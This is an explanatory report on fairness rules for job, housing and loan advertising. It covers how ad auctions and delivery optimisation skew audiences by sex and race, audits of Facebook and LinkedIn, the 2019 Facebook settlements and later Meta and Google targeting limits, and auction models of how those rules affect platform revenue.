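# Fairness rules for job, housing and loan advertising: who sees the advertisements and what the rules do to platform revenue

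## How ad auctions decide who sees a job or loan advertisement

Online platforms such as Facebook, Google and LinkedIn sell advertising space by auction, one user and one page view at a time. Employers, landlords, lenders and colleges buy space in the same auctions as clothes shops and phone companies. They use it for economic-opportunity advertisements, which promote jobs, homes, loans, courses and similar offers to which anti-discrimination law or policy seeks to protect access. The law forbids discrimination, in certain fields, on characteristics such as sex, race or age, which lawyers call protected attributes.

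Advertisements for jobs, housing and loans often reach one sex or racial group more than another, even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone. Some rules try to correct this by barring advertisers from using protected attributes to choose audiences or set bids, while others require the platform to show the advertisement equally across groups. Both kinds of rule change who wins each auction, and therefore what advertisers pay the platform and how many people an employer can reach on a given budget.

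### From page load to advertisement

An advertiser chooses the audience that may see an online advertisement, a step called targeting. The platform then decides, auction by auction, who in that audience sees it. This second step is called delivery.

On Facebook, an advertiser can target people by place, by interest, by an uploaded list of names or phone numbers, or by similarity to the people on such a list. It also sets a budget and picks a goal, such as the most views, clicks or completed applications. Advertisers rarely bid for individual users, because nobody could do that by hand for millions of page views. Instead, they use automatic bidding, in which the platform bids on their behalf and tries to get as much of the chosen goal as the budget will buy (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024, *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*).

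When a user opens the app and an ad slot is available, the platform gathers every advertisement whose targeting includes that user, calculates a bid for each, and runs an auction. The highest bid does not always win. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) explains that platforms sometimes pass over an advertiser who has just won an auction for the same user, and that they may spread an advertiser's budget over the campaign instead of spending it all at the start.

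On the wider web, several companies share this work. A website offers the slot through an exchange, and firms acting for advertisers bid for it. Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024), in *FairJob*, a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, point out that the firm that wins the auction still has to choose which of its client's products to show. It may show a senior post to one user and an assistant's post to another.

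The classic format is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a shop bids 10 cents and a bank bids 7, the shop gets the slot for 7 cents. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid anything other than what the slot is worth to it. Bidding less could lose it a slot worth more than the price, and bidding more could make it pay more than the slot is worth. Google and Facebook use variants of this format, according to *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019).

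The variants matter, because the platforms do not rank advertisements on money alone. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks them by "total value". Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is an estimate of how good the advertisement's text and image are. Multiplying the bid by the action rate turns a price per click into a price per showing. For example, an advertiser who offers $2 for a click from a user with a 1 per cent chance of clicking in effect offers 2 cents to show the advertisement. Meta's machine-learning models set every term, including the bid under automatic bidding, and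 the advertiser sees none of them. Google's display network works similarly. *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score as the factors that rank an advertisement.

Studies of fairness rules often examine their effect on the platform's "profit". The word mostly means advertising revenue, the total that advertisers pay the platform, because the models set the platform's own costs at zero. Celis and colleagues use the word "revenue" instead, and in their model the platform maximises this total. Most of the figures therefore leave out any cost of building or running a fairness system.

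### Discriminatory targeting

The simplest way for an advertiser to skew an audience is to use targeting options that exclude a group. In 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica bought Facebook housing advertisements that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Under a 2019 settlement, Facebook stopped letting housing, job and credit advertisers target by age, sex or postcode. Advertisers can still discriminate to some extent by other means. Baumann and colleagues mention targeting interests that are much more common in one group than another, and uploading contact lists that already overrepresent one group.

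The harder cases involve advertisers with no such intention.

### Competitive spillover

Suppose an employer bids 6 cents to show a job advertisement to any user. A clothes retailer in the same auctions bids 8 cents for women and 4 cents for men, because women buy more from it.

| User | Employer bids | Retailer bids | Winner | Winner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6 cents | 8 cents | Retailer | 6 cents |
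| Man | 6 cents | 4 cents | Employer | 4 cents |

If 100 women and 100 men open the app, the employer reaches all the men and none of the women, even though it did not target by sex. The retailer targeted only women, which is lawful for a clothing advertisement. This skew in delivery is called competitive spillover, and it arises when other advertisers outbid the opportunity advertiser for one group. The platform earns $10 from the 200 auctions, $6 of it from the retailer.

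The best-known evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019). Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to run the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, targeting all men and women over 18. The website initially offered at most 20 cents a click, then raised the limit to as much as 60 cents in the 29 countries where the campaign was struggling to find viewers.

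Men got about 2.53 million impressions (an impression is one showing of an advertisement) and women about 1.98 million. The gap was widest in mid-career, with men aged 35 to 44 getting 45 per cent more impressions than women of the same age. Reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement, was also higher among men. Women who saw the advertisement tended to see it more often than men did, so the impression count, if anything, understates how many women missed it.

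Lambrecht and Tucker then worked through the obvious explanations. Women were not less interested: they clicked on 0.167 per cent of impressions and men on 0.131 per cent. Nor were women scarce on Facebook, where they made up 59 per cent of active users. Perhaps, then, the software had absorbed local prejudice about women and work. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries on women's employment, girls' schooling, a World Bank index of legal and social equality, and national income, and none of these explained the gap in reach. (For impressions two of the five measures did show an effect, but in opposite directions, which is hard to read as prejudice.)

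The remaining explanation was price. Facebook at the time suggested bids to advertisers for each group, and these averaged about 5 cents more for women, against a typical suggested bid of 45 cents. The difference was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. The website paid almost the same for a click from either sex, about 12 cents, as one would expect with a single bid limit for everybody, because it lost the expensive auctions for women and paid only for clicks from auctions it won. Data from a separate online retailer suggested why other firms pay more to reach women, since women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in the basket.

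Smaller repeats in the United States also delivered more impressions to men than to women. On Google's display network, women got 36 per cent of impressions and men 51 per cent, with the rest unidentified. Twitter delivered about 52,000 impressions to women and 66,000 to men. The gap was widest on Instagram, with 1,560 impressions for women and 9,595 for men, but men also clicked more often there, so price may not fully explain the difference.

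Lambrecht and Tucker call their own evidence on other advertisers' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right because they saw suggested bids and outcomes but not the auctions themselves. They also tried to apply the natural remedy, running separate campaigns for women and men and paying whatever each cost. Facebook rejected the advertisement because its policy did not let employment advertisers exclude either sex.

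Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly the same year. They ran one advertisement to one audience and changed only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 per cent of the people reached at the lowest budgets and under 45 per cent at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the audience was all American users. Advertisers with small budgets reach the users who are cheapest to advertise to, and on Facebook in 2019 those users were disproportionately men.

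### Optimisation for predicted clicks

A job advertisement can fail to reach women even when no advertiser bids more for them. Suppose an employer bids $2 a click for everyone, and the platform predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women will click. Under Meta's formula, ignoring the quality score, the advertisement is worth 4 cents in an auction for a man and 2 cents in an auction for a woman. A rival advertisement worth 3 cents for either sex will then win every auction for a woman and lose every auction for a man. The skew here comes from the platform's click predictions.

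Competition from other advertisers and the platform's treatment of an advertisement's content both affect who sees it, and in practice the two effects are mixed together. Ali and colleagues separated them by running several advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Each advertisement therefore faced the same competition, including the prices other advertisers were paying to reach women that day. If one still went mostly to men and another mostly to women, the difference must have come from how the platform treated their content.

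The content of an advertisement also strongly affected who saw it. An advertisement for bodybuilding went to an audience over 75 per cent male, and one for cosmetics to an audience over 90 per cent female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two images six and a half hours into a run, the audiences almost completely reversed within about an hour, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before. The researchers also made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that they looked like blank white squares to people. Across all American users, the "masculine" versions reached an audience about 58 per cent male and the "feminine" ones an audience about 44 per cent male. Since people could not see what these pictures showed, Facebook's software was evidently classifying images automatically and steering delivery from the start, before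 it had any clicks to learn from.

The team then advertised real job listings in eleven occupations, using five different photographs for each, and ran every advertisement for 24 hours to the same audience in North Carolina. Facebook does not report race, so they built the audience from state voter records that do, taking white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another. They could then infer race from Facebook's reports of where people saw each advertisement. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience was 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 per cent Black for taxi jobs. Audiences for housing advertisements skewed little by sex but considerably by race, from 51 per cent Black for some advertisements to over 72 per cent for others.

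### What later audits found

Ali and colleagues did not rule out one defence for the platform. More men than women may be qualified to fell trees, or want to. American employment law lets an employer prefer people with a genuine occupational qualification, and a platform could argue that its predictions merely reflect who is qualified.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed their test to meet that argument. They paired jobs with near-identical requirements at employers with very different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both want delivery drivers, but 98 per cent of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. For software engineers they used Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff a car dealer and a jeweller. If qualifications explained delivery, the two advertisements in a pair should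 reach the same mix of people. To check, they compared the share of women who saw each, s₁ and s₂, using a standard test:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s is the share of women in the two audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A value above 1.96 means chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

On Facebook, all nine runs, three for each kind of job, showed a significant gap that followed the make-up of the existing workforce. Netflix's advertisement, for example, went to more women than Nvidia's. On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs showed a significant gap, and it barely crossed the threshold. LinkedIn's good result deserves some caution because LinkedIn does not report sex. The auditors inferred it from the viewer's county, and LinkedIn hides counties with very few viewers. In the runs for which they published a breakdown, they could not classify 31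 to 44 per cent of the audience.

They then repeated the Facebook runs, asking for as many viewers as possible instead of likely applicants. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each kind of job remained significantly skewed. Asking for clicks probably widens the gaps, but choosing a more neutral goal does not remove them. Facebook had stopped letting job advertisers target by sex and age before any of these runs.

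*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the method to colleges and race. Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public ones. The auditors matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones, all offering online degrees and none very selective, and ran the paired advertisements between April 2023 and April 2024. With neutral pictures of a campus or a logo, the for-profit college's advertisement reached a larger Black share in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The skew grew with pictures of students like those the colleges really use, rising from 7 to 11 percentage points for one pair.

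They also tested advertisements for three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one pairing, the audience was 52 per cent Black for the college's advertisement and 44 per cent Black for the public university's. Earlier research had linked for-profit colleges to more loan defaults and lower earnings, so being over-represented in the college's audience is no advantage. Meta was by then running a system to even out the delivery of housing, job and credit advertisements, but it did not cover education advertisements.

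Paired tests do not detect skew caused by other advertisers' bids, because both advertisements face the same rivals and this spillover cancels out. If both colleges' advertisements had gone to audiences 60 per cent Black because other firms were bidding more for white users, the test would have found no bias. These audits therefore isolate the effect of the platform's predictions but give little information about the total skew an employer faces.

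Where no voter file gives race or sex, auditors infer it from other data. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) showed in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that uncorrected inference errors make an audit miss real skew. For example, suppose two advertisements reach audiences that are 60 and 50 per cent Black, and the inference misclassifies one in five Black people and one in five others. The measured shares are then 56 and 50 per cent, so a ten-point gap looks like six. The paper proposes a correction for the expected error. Because inference errors mostly hide skew, an uncorrected audit that finds no skew is weaker evidence than one that finds it.

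### Equal treatment and equal exposure

Under an equal treatment rule, the opportunity advertiser must bid or spend the same amount per user for every group. Under an equal exposure rule, the same share of each group must see the advertisement. Statisticians call this statistical parity or demographic parity.

It is tempting to think the first delivers the second. The employer and the retailer from the earlier example show why it does not. Keep the retailer at 8 cents for women and 4 for men, keep 100 users of each sex, and let the employer try different bids:

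| Employer's bid (women / men) | Women reached | Men reached | Equal treatment? | Equal exposure? | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 6 cents | 0 | 100 | Yes | No | $10 |
| 9 / 6 cents | 100 | 100 | No | Yes | $12 |
| 9 / 9 cents | 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes | $12 |
| 3 / 3 cents | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | $6 |

When the employer bid the same amount for men and women, its audience was as unequal as possible. It reached an equal audience by bidding different amounts. Equal bids guarantee equal exposure only when rival advertisers value the two groups alike and the platform predicts the same clicks from each, or when the employer bids so high or so low that neither factor matters. Spending the same amount on each group doesn't guarantee equal exposure either. If the employer spends $4 on each sex, it reaches 100 men at 4 cents each and 50 women at 8 cents each.

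In the table, a bid of 9 cents satisfies both rules, but the employer then pays 8 cents to show the advertisement to each woman, when a showing is worth only 6 cents to it. Platform revenue goes up, but the retailer in this example does not respond, although a real one probably would. In the last row, the employer has cut its bid to 3 cents, which satisfies both rules but means that nobody sees the job advertisement.

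Equal exposure means showing the advertisement to the same share of eligible women and eligible men, so the audience need not be half women and half men. If 60 of every 100 eligible users are women, showing it to a fifth of each group reaches 12 women and 8 men. The rule does not depend on who would want the job, and Baumann and colleagues note that even a perfect prediction of who is interested will break it when interest differs between groups. Whether this is a flaw in the prediction or in the rule depends on how much one thinks current interest in, say, engineering jobs reflects who has seen them advertised before.

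## The ban on targeting by age, sex and postcode

Until 2019, employers and landlords advertising on Facebook had the same targeting options as a clothes shop. They could include or exclude users by age, sex, postcode and more than a thousand interests and habits. ProPublica was able to exclude African Americans and Jews, among other groups, from its test housing advertisements. Its reporters also found job advertisements from companies such as Uber and Verizon Wireless that excluded users by age and sex.

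### The 2019 settlements

Between November 2016 and September 2018, civil rights groups, a trade union, workers and consumers brought five legal actions against Facebook. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued over housing advertisements. The Communications Workers of America filed complaints about age and sex discrimination in job advertisements with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law.

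The plaintiffs objected to other targeting options besides age and sex, according to the *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement by Facebook, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other parties. Advertisers could target users by interests associated with a race or family status. They could draw a small circle on the map, which in a segregated city can pick out a racial group. They could also use Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble those on a list, such as a firm's current customers.

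Facebook settled all five actions in March 2019. Under the terms in the ACLU's *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief*, it had until 30 September to build a separate route for placing housing, employment and credit advertisements, with far fewer targeting options. Advertisers using it could no longer choose users by age, sex or ZIP code, the American postcode. Any area they chose had to extend at least 15 miles from an address or from the centre of a town. The parties could later agree to change the 15-mile minimum for housing advertisements if the facts showed that it did nothing about racial segregation.

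Facebook also had to remove every interest whose name described a protected group or seemed to be associated with one. Advertisers could use the remaining interests to include people but not to exclude them. Before the settlement, a landlord could exclude "soccer moms" or people who had joined a group on black hair care (MarketBeat, 2019).

Facebook agreed to ask advertisers whether they were placing a housing, job or credit advertisement, and to look for advertisers who failed to declare one. It also promised a page where anyone could search all current housing advertisements, including those aimed at other people. The page helps people who are already looking for a flat, but does little for those who would have moved only if they had come across a good offer.

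In the settlement, Facebook promised to consult academics and civil rights groups about possible bias in its software, report to the plaintiffs and consider their recommendations. It did not promise to change who within the audience would see an advertisement.

### What Meta and Google allow in 2026

The agreement's three-year term ended in 2022, but Meta has kept the restrictions and widened them. It applied them to advertisements reaching Canada from December 2020 and Europe from December 2021. In January 2025 it replaced "credit" in the United States with the broader "financial products and services", according to its developer guide *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* standard also requires all advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial advertisements and to use only approved targeting options for them.

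Google made a similar change on 19 October 2020, when it stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit in the United States and Canada from targeting by sex, age, parental status, marital status or postcode (Google, *Update to Personalized advertising policies*, 2020). It extended the rule from credit to consumer finance in February 2024, according to the trade site Search Engine Roundtable (*Google Ads Won't Allow Personalized Ads For Consumer Finance In February 2024*, 2023). The rule was still in place in the May 2026 version of Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising*. Schwartz's *Google Ads Prohibits Targeting Users Based On Prohibited Content Interests* (2026) reported that Google added a line to that policy in November 2026, but the line concerns products that Google bans from its network altogether.

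| Option for opportunity advertisers | Meta | Google (US and Canada) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Fixed at 18 to 65+, except for credit advertisements in Europe | Unavailable |
| Sex | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Postcode | Unavailable | Unavailable, except the first three characters of a Canadian code |
| Smallest circle on the map | 15-mile radius, or 15 km in Europe | 1 km radius |
| Interests | From an approved list, to include only | Google's ready-made audiences |

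Meta and Google differ most on geography. The smallest circle an American employer can target covers about 1,800 square kilometres on Meta and about three on Google. A landlord can therefore still advertise to a single neighbourhood on Google, but not by entering its postcode.

Neither company's list includes education. A college advertising a degree can therefore use targeting options that an employer cannot, though Meta's general ban on discriminatory targeting still applies.

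Meta also blocks bid multipliers in these campaigns. A bid multiplier is an instruction to bid more or less for certain users, for example 30 per cent more for men. Employers therefore cannot exclude women or instruct Meta to bid less for them. For advertisers, this comes close to an equal treatment rule, although Meta's automatic bidding can still bid different amounts for different users.

### Lookalike audiences without age or sex

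After the settlement, Facebook offered opportunity advertisers a version of Lookalike Audiences called Special Ad Audiences, which did not use age, sex, relationship status, religion, politics, school or postcode. It could still use profession, field of study, region and much of what people did on the platform, such as the pages they visited and the advertisements they responded to.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made the audiences more balanced. They used public voter records in New York to make lists of 10,000 people each, ranging from all women to all men. They gave each list to both tools, asked for the 1 per cent of American users most like the people on it, and ran the same generic advertisement for Google's search engine to both audiences.

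When the list contained only women, the advertisement reached an audience that was 96.1 per cent female through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2 per cent female through Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99 and over 95 per cent male, respectively. With either tool, a list of people aged 18 to 24 produced an audience with an average age of about 22.

To measure race, the team used the reach estimates that Facebook gives advertisers before they buy. In one example, Facebook estimated that an advertiser could reach 81,000 people a day from a list of 900,000 white voters in North Carolina. A Lookalike audience in the state had an estimated reach of 397,000, which fell to 360,000 when the researchers excluded the people on that list. The Lookalike audience therefore contained about 37,000 of the 81,000 white voters whom Facebook could reach, or about 46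 per cent. The team repeated this with a list of Black voters and compared the two shares.

| People on the advertiser's list | Tool | Share of Black voters in the new audience | Share of white voters in the new audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

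On these figures, the tool that ignored protected attributes was no better, and the ratio between its two shares was wider. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 fresh lists for each race, Special Ad Audiences came out slightly less skewed than Lookalikes, but both were heavily skewed. The method covers only people who appear in the voter lists, and most members of the new audiences did not, so Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the result on race as suggestive. Because the test delivered no advertisements, the delivery software cannot have caused the skew.

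The team also acted as an employer looking for more people like its current staff. They generated every possible Facebook staff email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, about 12.4 million, and uploaded them to Facebook, which matched 11,000 to real accounts. For comparison, they uploaded random American phone numbers until 11,000 of those matched too. They then ran the same job advertisement, at the same time and on the same budget, to a Special Ad audience built from each list.

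The audience based on Facebook's staff was 88 per cent male, compared with 54 per cent for the random one. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 per cent of the staff-based audience and 15 per cent of the random one. An employer who followed the rules and used a tool that Facebook had designed to comply with the settlement would have advertised mainly to young men.

All of this can happen without a fault in the software, and Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The tool looks for users who share whatever distinguishes the people on the list from everybody else. If the list is all women, much of what distinguishes them will be habits more common among women, so the tool will mostly find women. Removing the sex field takes away only one of many signals. Facebook had argued in the litigation that advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where and how they published,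 which is hard to reconcile with a tool that chooses the audience for them.

The finding also mattered for policy outside advertising. In August 2019 the federal housing department proposed a rule that would have let a company answer some discrimination claims by showing that its model did not rely on protected attributes or close substitutes for them. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that their results showed this approach was flawed, because many weak clues can together reveal a protected attribute even when no single clue does.

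Meta has since withdrawn Special Ad Audiences. It stopped using them for housing under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, which also led it to build a new delivery system, and it later told developers in its documentation that they could no longer create such audiences at all. Housing, employment and financial advertisers cannot use ordinary Lookalikes either. They can still upload some customer lists, so a firm whose customers are mostly men can reach those men directly, but it cannot ask Meta to find more people like them.

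### Interests that stand in for a group

Choosing an audience by interest can produce the same skew without any software that looks for similar people. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men and women, and 30 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men follow pages about a hobby. An advertiser who selects that interest gets an audience with six women for every man.

The 2019 settlement partly dealt with this by requiring Facebook to remove interests whose names described a protected group or seemed related to one. But an interest with a neutral name could stay on the list even if nearly everyone who held it was male. Checking the make-up of each interest group would have caught more of these cases, although somebody would then have had to decide how much skew was too much.

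Google's *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy* listed household income and home ownership among the targeting options still available after the 2020 change. In the United States, both differ a good deal by race and age. Lenders have obvious commercial reasons to use them, so targeting by income or home ownership is harder to judge than excluding people interested in black hair care. It is also an easier way to exclude people without seeming to.

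The delivery skew that Ali and colleagues had found also persisted after the change of tool. When Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised supermarket jobs and artificial intelligence jobs to the Special Ad audience built from random phone numbers, the audience reached was 72 per cent female for the supermarket jobs and 66 per cent male for the artificial intelligence jobs.

### What withholding an attribute does to prices

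Advertisers who cannot see a user's sex have to bid their average value across men and women, which can raise or lower the price. For example, two advertisers might compete in a second-price auction, with equal numbers of men and women online. Advertiser A values showing its advertisement to a woman at 10 cents and to a man at 2 cents. Advertiser B's values are the reverse.

If advertisers A and B can both bid by sex, A bids 10 cents for each woman and B bids 2, so A wins. For each man the bids are reversed, so B wins. The winner pays the loser's bid, so every slot sells for 2 cents, although the winner would have paid up to 10.

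Now suppose neither can tell men from women. For A, the average slot is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 cents

and the sum for B comes out the same. Both bid 6, one of them wins at random, and the price is 6. The platform's revenue has tripled.

The platform's extra revenue comes from the advertisers. With targeting, the winner of each slot paid 2 cents for a slot worth 10 cents to it and kept the other 8. Without targeting, the winner pays 6 cents for a slot worth 6 on average and keeps nothing. The platform gains only 4 of the 8 cents that the advertisers lose. The other 4 go to no one, because half the advertisements now reach people the advertiser cares little about.

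The result reverses with more competition. Suppose there is a second advertiser of each kind, so that two firms value women at 10 and two value men at 10. With targeting, the two firms that want each sex bid against each other and the price of a slot reaches 10. If users' sex is hidden, all four firms bid 6, so the price is 6 and the platform loses 40 per cent of its revenue.

| Advertisers | Price with targeting | Price without targeting |
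|---|---|---|
| One wants women, one wants men | 2 cents | 6 cents |
| Two want women, one wants men | 10 cents for women, 2 cents for men (average 6) | 6 cents |
| Two want women, two want men | 10 cents | 6 cents |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Hiding the user's sex lowers the bids of advertisers who especially want that user and raises the bids of those who have little interest in that user. For a female user, the runner-up's bid therefore rises if only one firm wants women, because the runner-up is a firm that does not, and falls if two firms want women, because the runner-up is one of them.

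Economists call this kind of pooling "conflation". *Online Advertising* (Levin and Milgrom, 2009) applied the idea to internet advertising, where narrow targeting leaves few bidders for each slot. If a platform offers advertisers every detail about its users, each user may attract one keen buyer and no competing bidders.

Real advertisers do not arrive in matched pairs, but the pattern survives if their interests are random. Suppose each advertiser, independently of the others, has an even chance of valuing any given user at 10 or at 2. If nobody can tell the users apart, everyone bids 6 and the price is 6 however many bidders there are. If each advertiser can see what a user is worth to it, the price is 10 when at least two of them value the user highly and 2 otherwise. With two bidders the chance of that is one in four, so the average price is

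¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4 cents

With three bidders, the chance is one in two and the average price is 6, the same as without the information. With four, the chance is 11 in 16 and the average price is 7.5.

*When Does Improved Targeting Increase Revenue?* (Hummel and McAfee, 2016) proves a much more general version. Better targeting lowers revenue in a second-price auction with two bidders and raises it with four or more. The result for four or more assumes that the bidders' values come from the same distribution and that very high values are not too common. Hummel worked at Google and McAfee at Microsoft, and both companies had an interest in the answer.

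Advertisers are rarely so alike; one big retailer may want to reach women far more than anyone else does. Hummel and McAfee found that when bidders differ, better targeting raises revenue if the most frequent winner wins less than 30.4 per cent of the time. Above that level it can lower revenue, so a platform has most to gain from hiding information in markets that one advertiser dominates.

A platform usually earns the most by giving advertisers some information but not all of it. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, found that a seller in a second-price auction should tell a bidder exactly what a slot is worth to it when the value is low, and pool the high values so that the bidder cannot tell a very good slot from a merely good one. Competition is weak at high values, so a bidder who knew the exact value could win the slot,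 pay only the runner-up's much lower bid and keep the difference. A legal ban on using age or sex is not based on these considerations, so there is no reason to expect it to hide the information that a platform would most like to hide.

### Evidence from advertising markets

Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2021) studied how targeting affects revenue, using click data from a large mobile advertising network in an Asian country. They predicted how likely users were to click on each advertisement, then simulated the auctions with more and less detailed targeting. Finer targeting increased the total value shared by the network and its advertisers, but the network's own revenue was highest when advertisers could not target people by their past behaviour. The simulation tested limits on behavioural targeting, so it does not estimate how a ban on targeting by age or sex would affect revenue.

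A lower price per click does not always mean lower revenue. When one platform introduced targeting by location in some of its markets, advertisers used it to avoid the poorer slots, so each auction had fewer bidders and the price of a click fell. Revenue still grew faster in those markets, partly because users clicked more often on advertisements that suited them. The simple example above keeps the number of clicks fixed, but a real platform sells more clicks when advertisements fit their audience better.

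None of this measures how the 2019 ban affected Facebook's revenue. Sapiezynski and colleagues recorded who was in the audiences but had no access to what other advertisers paid. Someone with Meta's auction records could make a fair estimate by comparing the prices of similar slots in the United States, Canada and Europe, because the restrictions began in the United States in December 2019, in Canada a year later and in Europe a year after that. The pandemic would complicate the comparison because it disrupted advertising markets in the same period.

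The effect is probably smaller than in the example, for two reasons. First, housing, job and loan advertisements are only some of those competing for each slot. Second, Facebook stopped these advertisers from targeting by age and sex but did not remove those traits, or everything correlated with them, from its own predictions. Under automatic bidding, an employer who knows nothing about a user still gets a bid based on Facebook's estimate of how likely that user is to click, so the slots are never fully pooled.

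The example also hides the user's sex from every advertiser, whereas the ban hides it only from those advertising jobs, housing or loans. A clothes retailer can still bid more for women than for men, while an employer in the same auction does not know the user's sex, so this kind of auction needs a separate model.

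## When only the employer must bid equally for every group

When an equal treatment rule applies only to the employer, a retailer in the same auction can adjust its own spending in response. Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay modelled this response in *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* (2021), since published in *Marketing Science*. In their model, the rule sometimes helps the disadvantaged group and sometimes harms it.

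The model uses no data. Yuan told Turner (2026), in *Digital platforms benefit from enacting fair-advertising policies, says Harbert researcher*, that this was an advantage because it let the team analyse policies that nobody had yet introduced. Without data, however, the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

### One employer, one retailer

Two advertisers compete for two groups of users, "protected" and "regular". Protected users are the ones retailers pay more to reach, and the usual example is women. The retailers Yuan and colleagues had in mind were stores such as Macy's and Target.

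The employer values a view by any user at αE. The retailer values a view by a protected user at αRp and a view by a regular user at αRr. The employer's value lies between the retailer's two values:

αRr < αE < αRp

There are Np protected users and Nr regular users, each of whom sees one advertisement. Each advertiser decides how much to spend on each group, and its share of a group's views equals its share of the spending on that group. If the employer spends 30 cents on women and the retailer spends 70, the employer gets 30 per cent of women's views.

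Economists call this a contest. It works like a raffle in which every cent buys one ticket. Economists have long used contests to study lobbying, where spending more improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* cites Tullock's 1980 essay on the subject, *Efficient Rent Seeking*.

An advertiser's profit is the value of its views minus its spending. Both advertisers choose their spending at the same time. The model's solution is an equilibrium, a pair of spending choices in which neither advertiser could gain by changing only its own.

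### Spending without a rule

Suppose the employer spends x on each protected user and the retailer spends y. The employer earns αE × x/(x + y) − x per user. It keeps raising x until one more cent of spending brings in exactly one more cent of value, which happens when

αE × y/(x + y)² = 1

The retailer does the same, so

αRp × x/(x + y)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives y/x = αRp/αE. The two advertisers therefore spend in proportion to how much they value the user, and the employer's share of protected users' views is

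αE/(αE + αRp)

The same steps give the employer a share αE/(αE + αRr) of regular users' views. The retailer values protected users more, so the employer always gets a smaller share of their views, an effect called competitive spillover.

Putting y/x back into either equation gives the total spending on each protected user, αE × αRp/(αE + αRp). Adding up both groups gives the platform's revenue:

revenue = αE × [αRp × Np/(αE + αRp) + αRr × Nr/(αE + αRr)]

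For example, suppose there are 100 women and 100 men, and a retailer values a view by a woman at 4 cents and a view by a man at 1 cent. An employer that values every view at 3 cents gets 43 per cent (3/7) of the women's views and 75 per cent (3/4) of the men's, a gap of 32 percentage points. The platform earns 171.4 cents from the women and 75 from the men, 246.4 in all.

### Equal spending on every user

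Equal treatment in the model means that the employer must spend the same amount per user on both groups. The retailer faces no such rule. If the employer spends x per user, the retailer's most profitable reply in a group that it values at αR is

y = √(αR × x) − x

Total spending per user in that group is then √(αR × x), and the employer's share of the views is √(x/αR).

The employer can no longer balance the last cent's cost and benefit within each group, so it balances them on average across all users. When the two groups are the same size, its spending works out as

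√x = (average of 1/√αRp and 1/√αRr) ÷ (1/αE + average of 1/αRp and 1/αRr)

With the numbers above, √x is 0.75/0.958, or 0.783, so the employer spends 0.61 cents on each user. This is between the 0.73 cents per woman and the 0.56 cents per man that it chose to spend when the two amounts could differ.

The table gives the results for this employer and for one that values each view at only 1.5 cents. Amounts are in cents, and the spending rows may not add up exactly to revenue because of rounding.

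| | αE = 3, no rule | αE = 3, equal treatment | αE = 1.5, no rule | αE = 1.5, equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's spending on women | 73.5 | 61.2 | 29.8 | 33.7 |
| Employer's spending on men | 56.3 | 61.2 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Retailer's spending on women | 98.0 | 95.3 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Retailer's spending on men | 18.8 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| Employer's share of women's views | 43% | 39% | 27% | 29% |
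| Employer's share of men's views | 75% | 78% | 60% | 58% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 32 | 39 | 33 | 29 |
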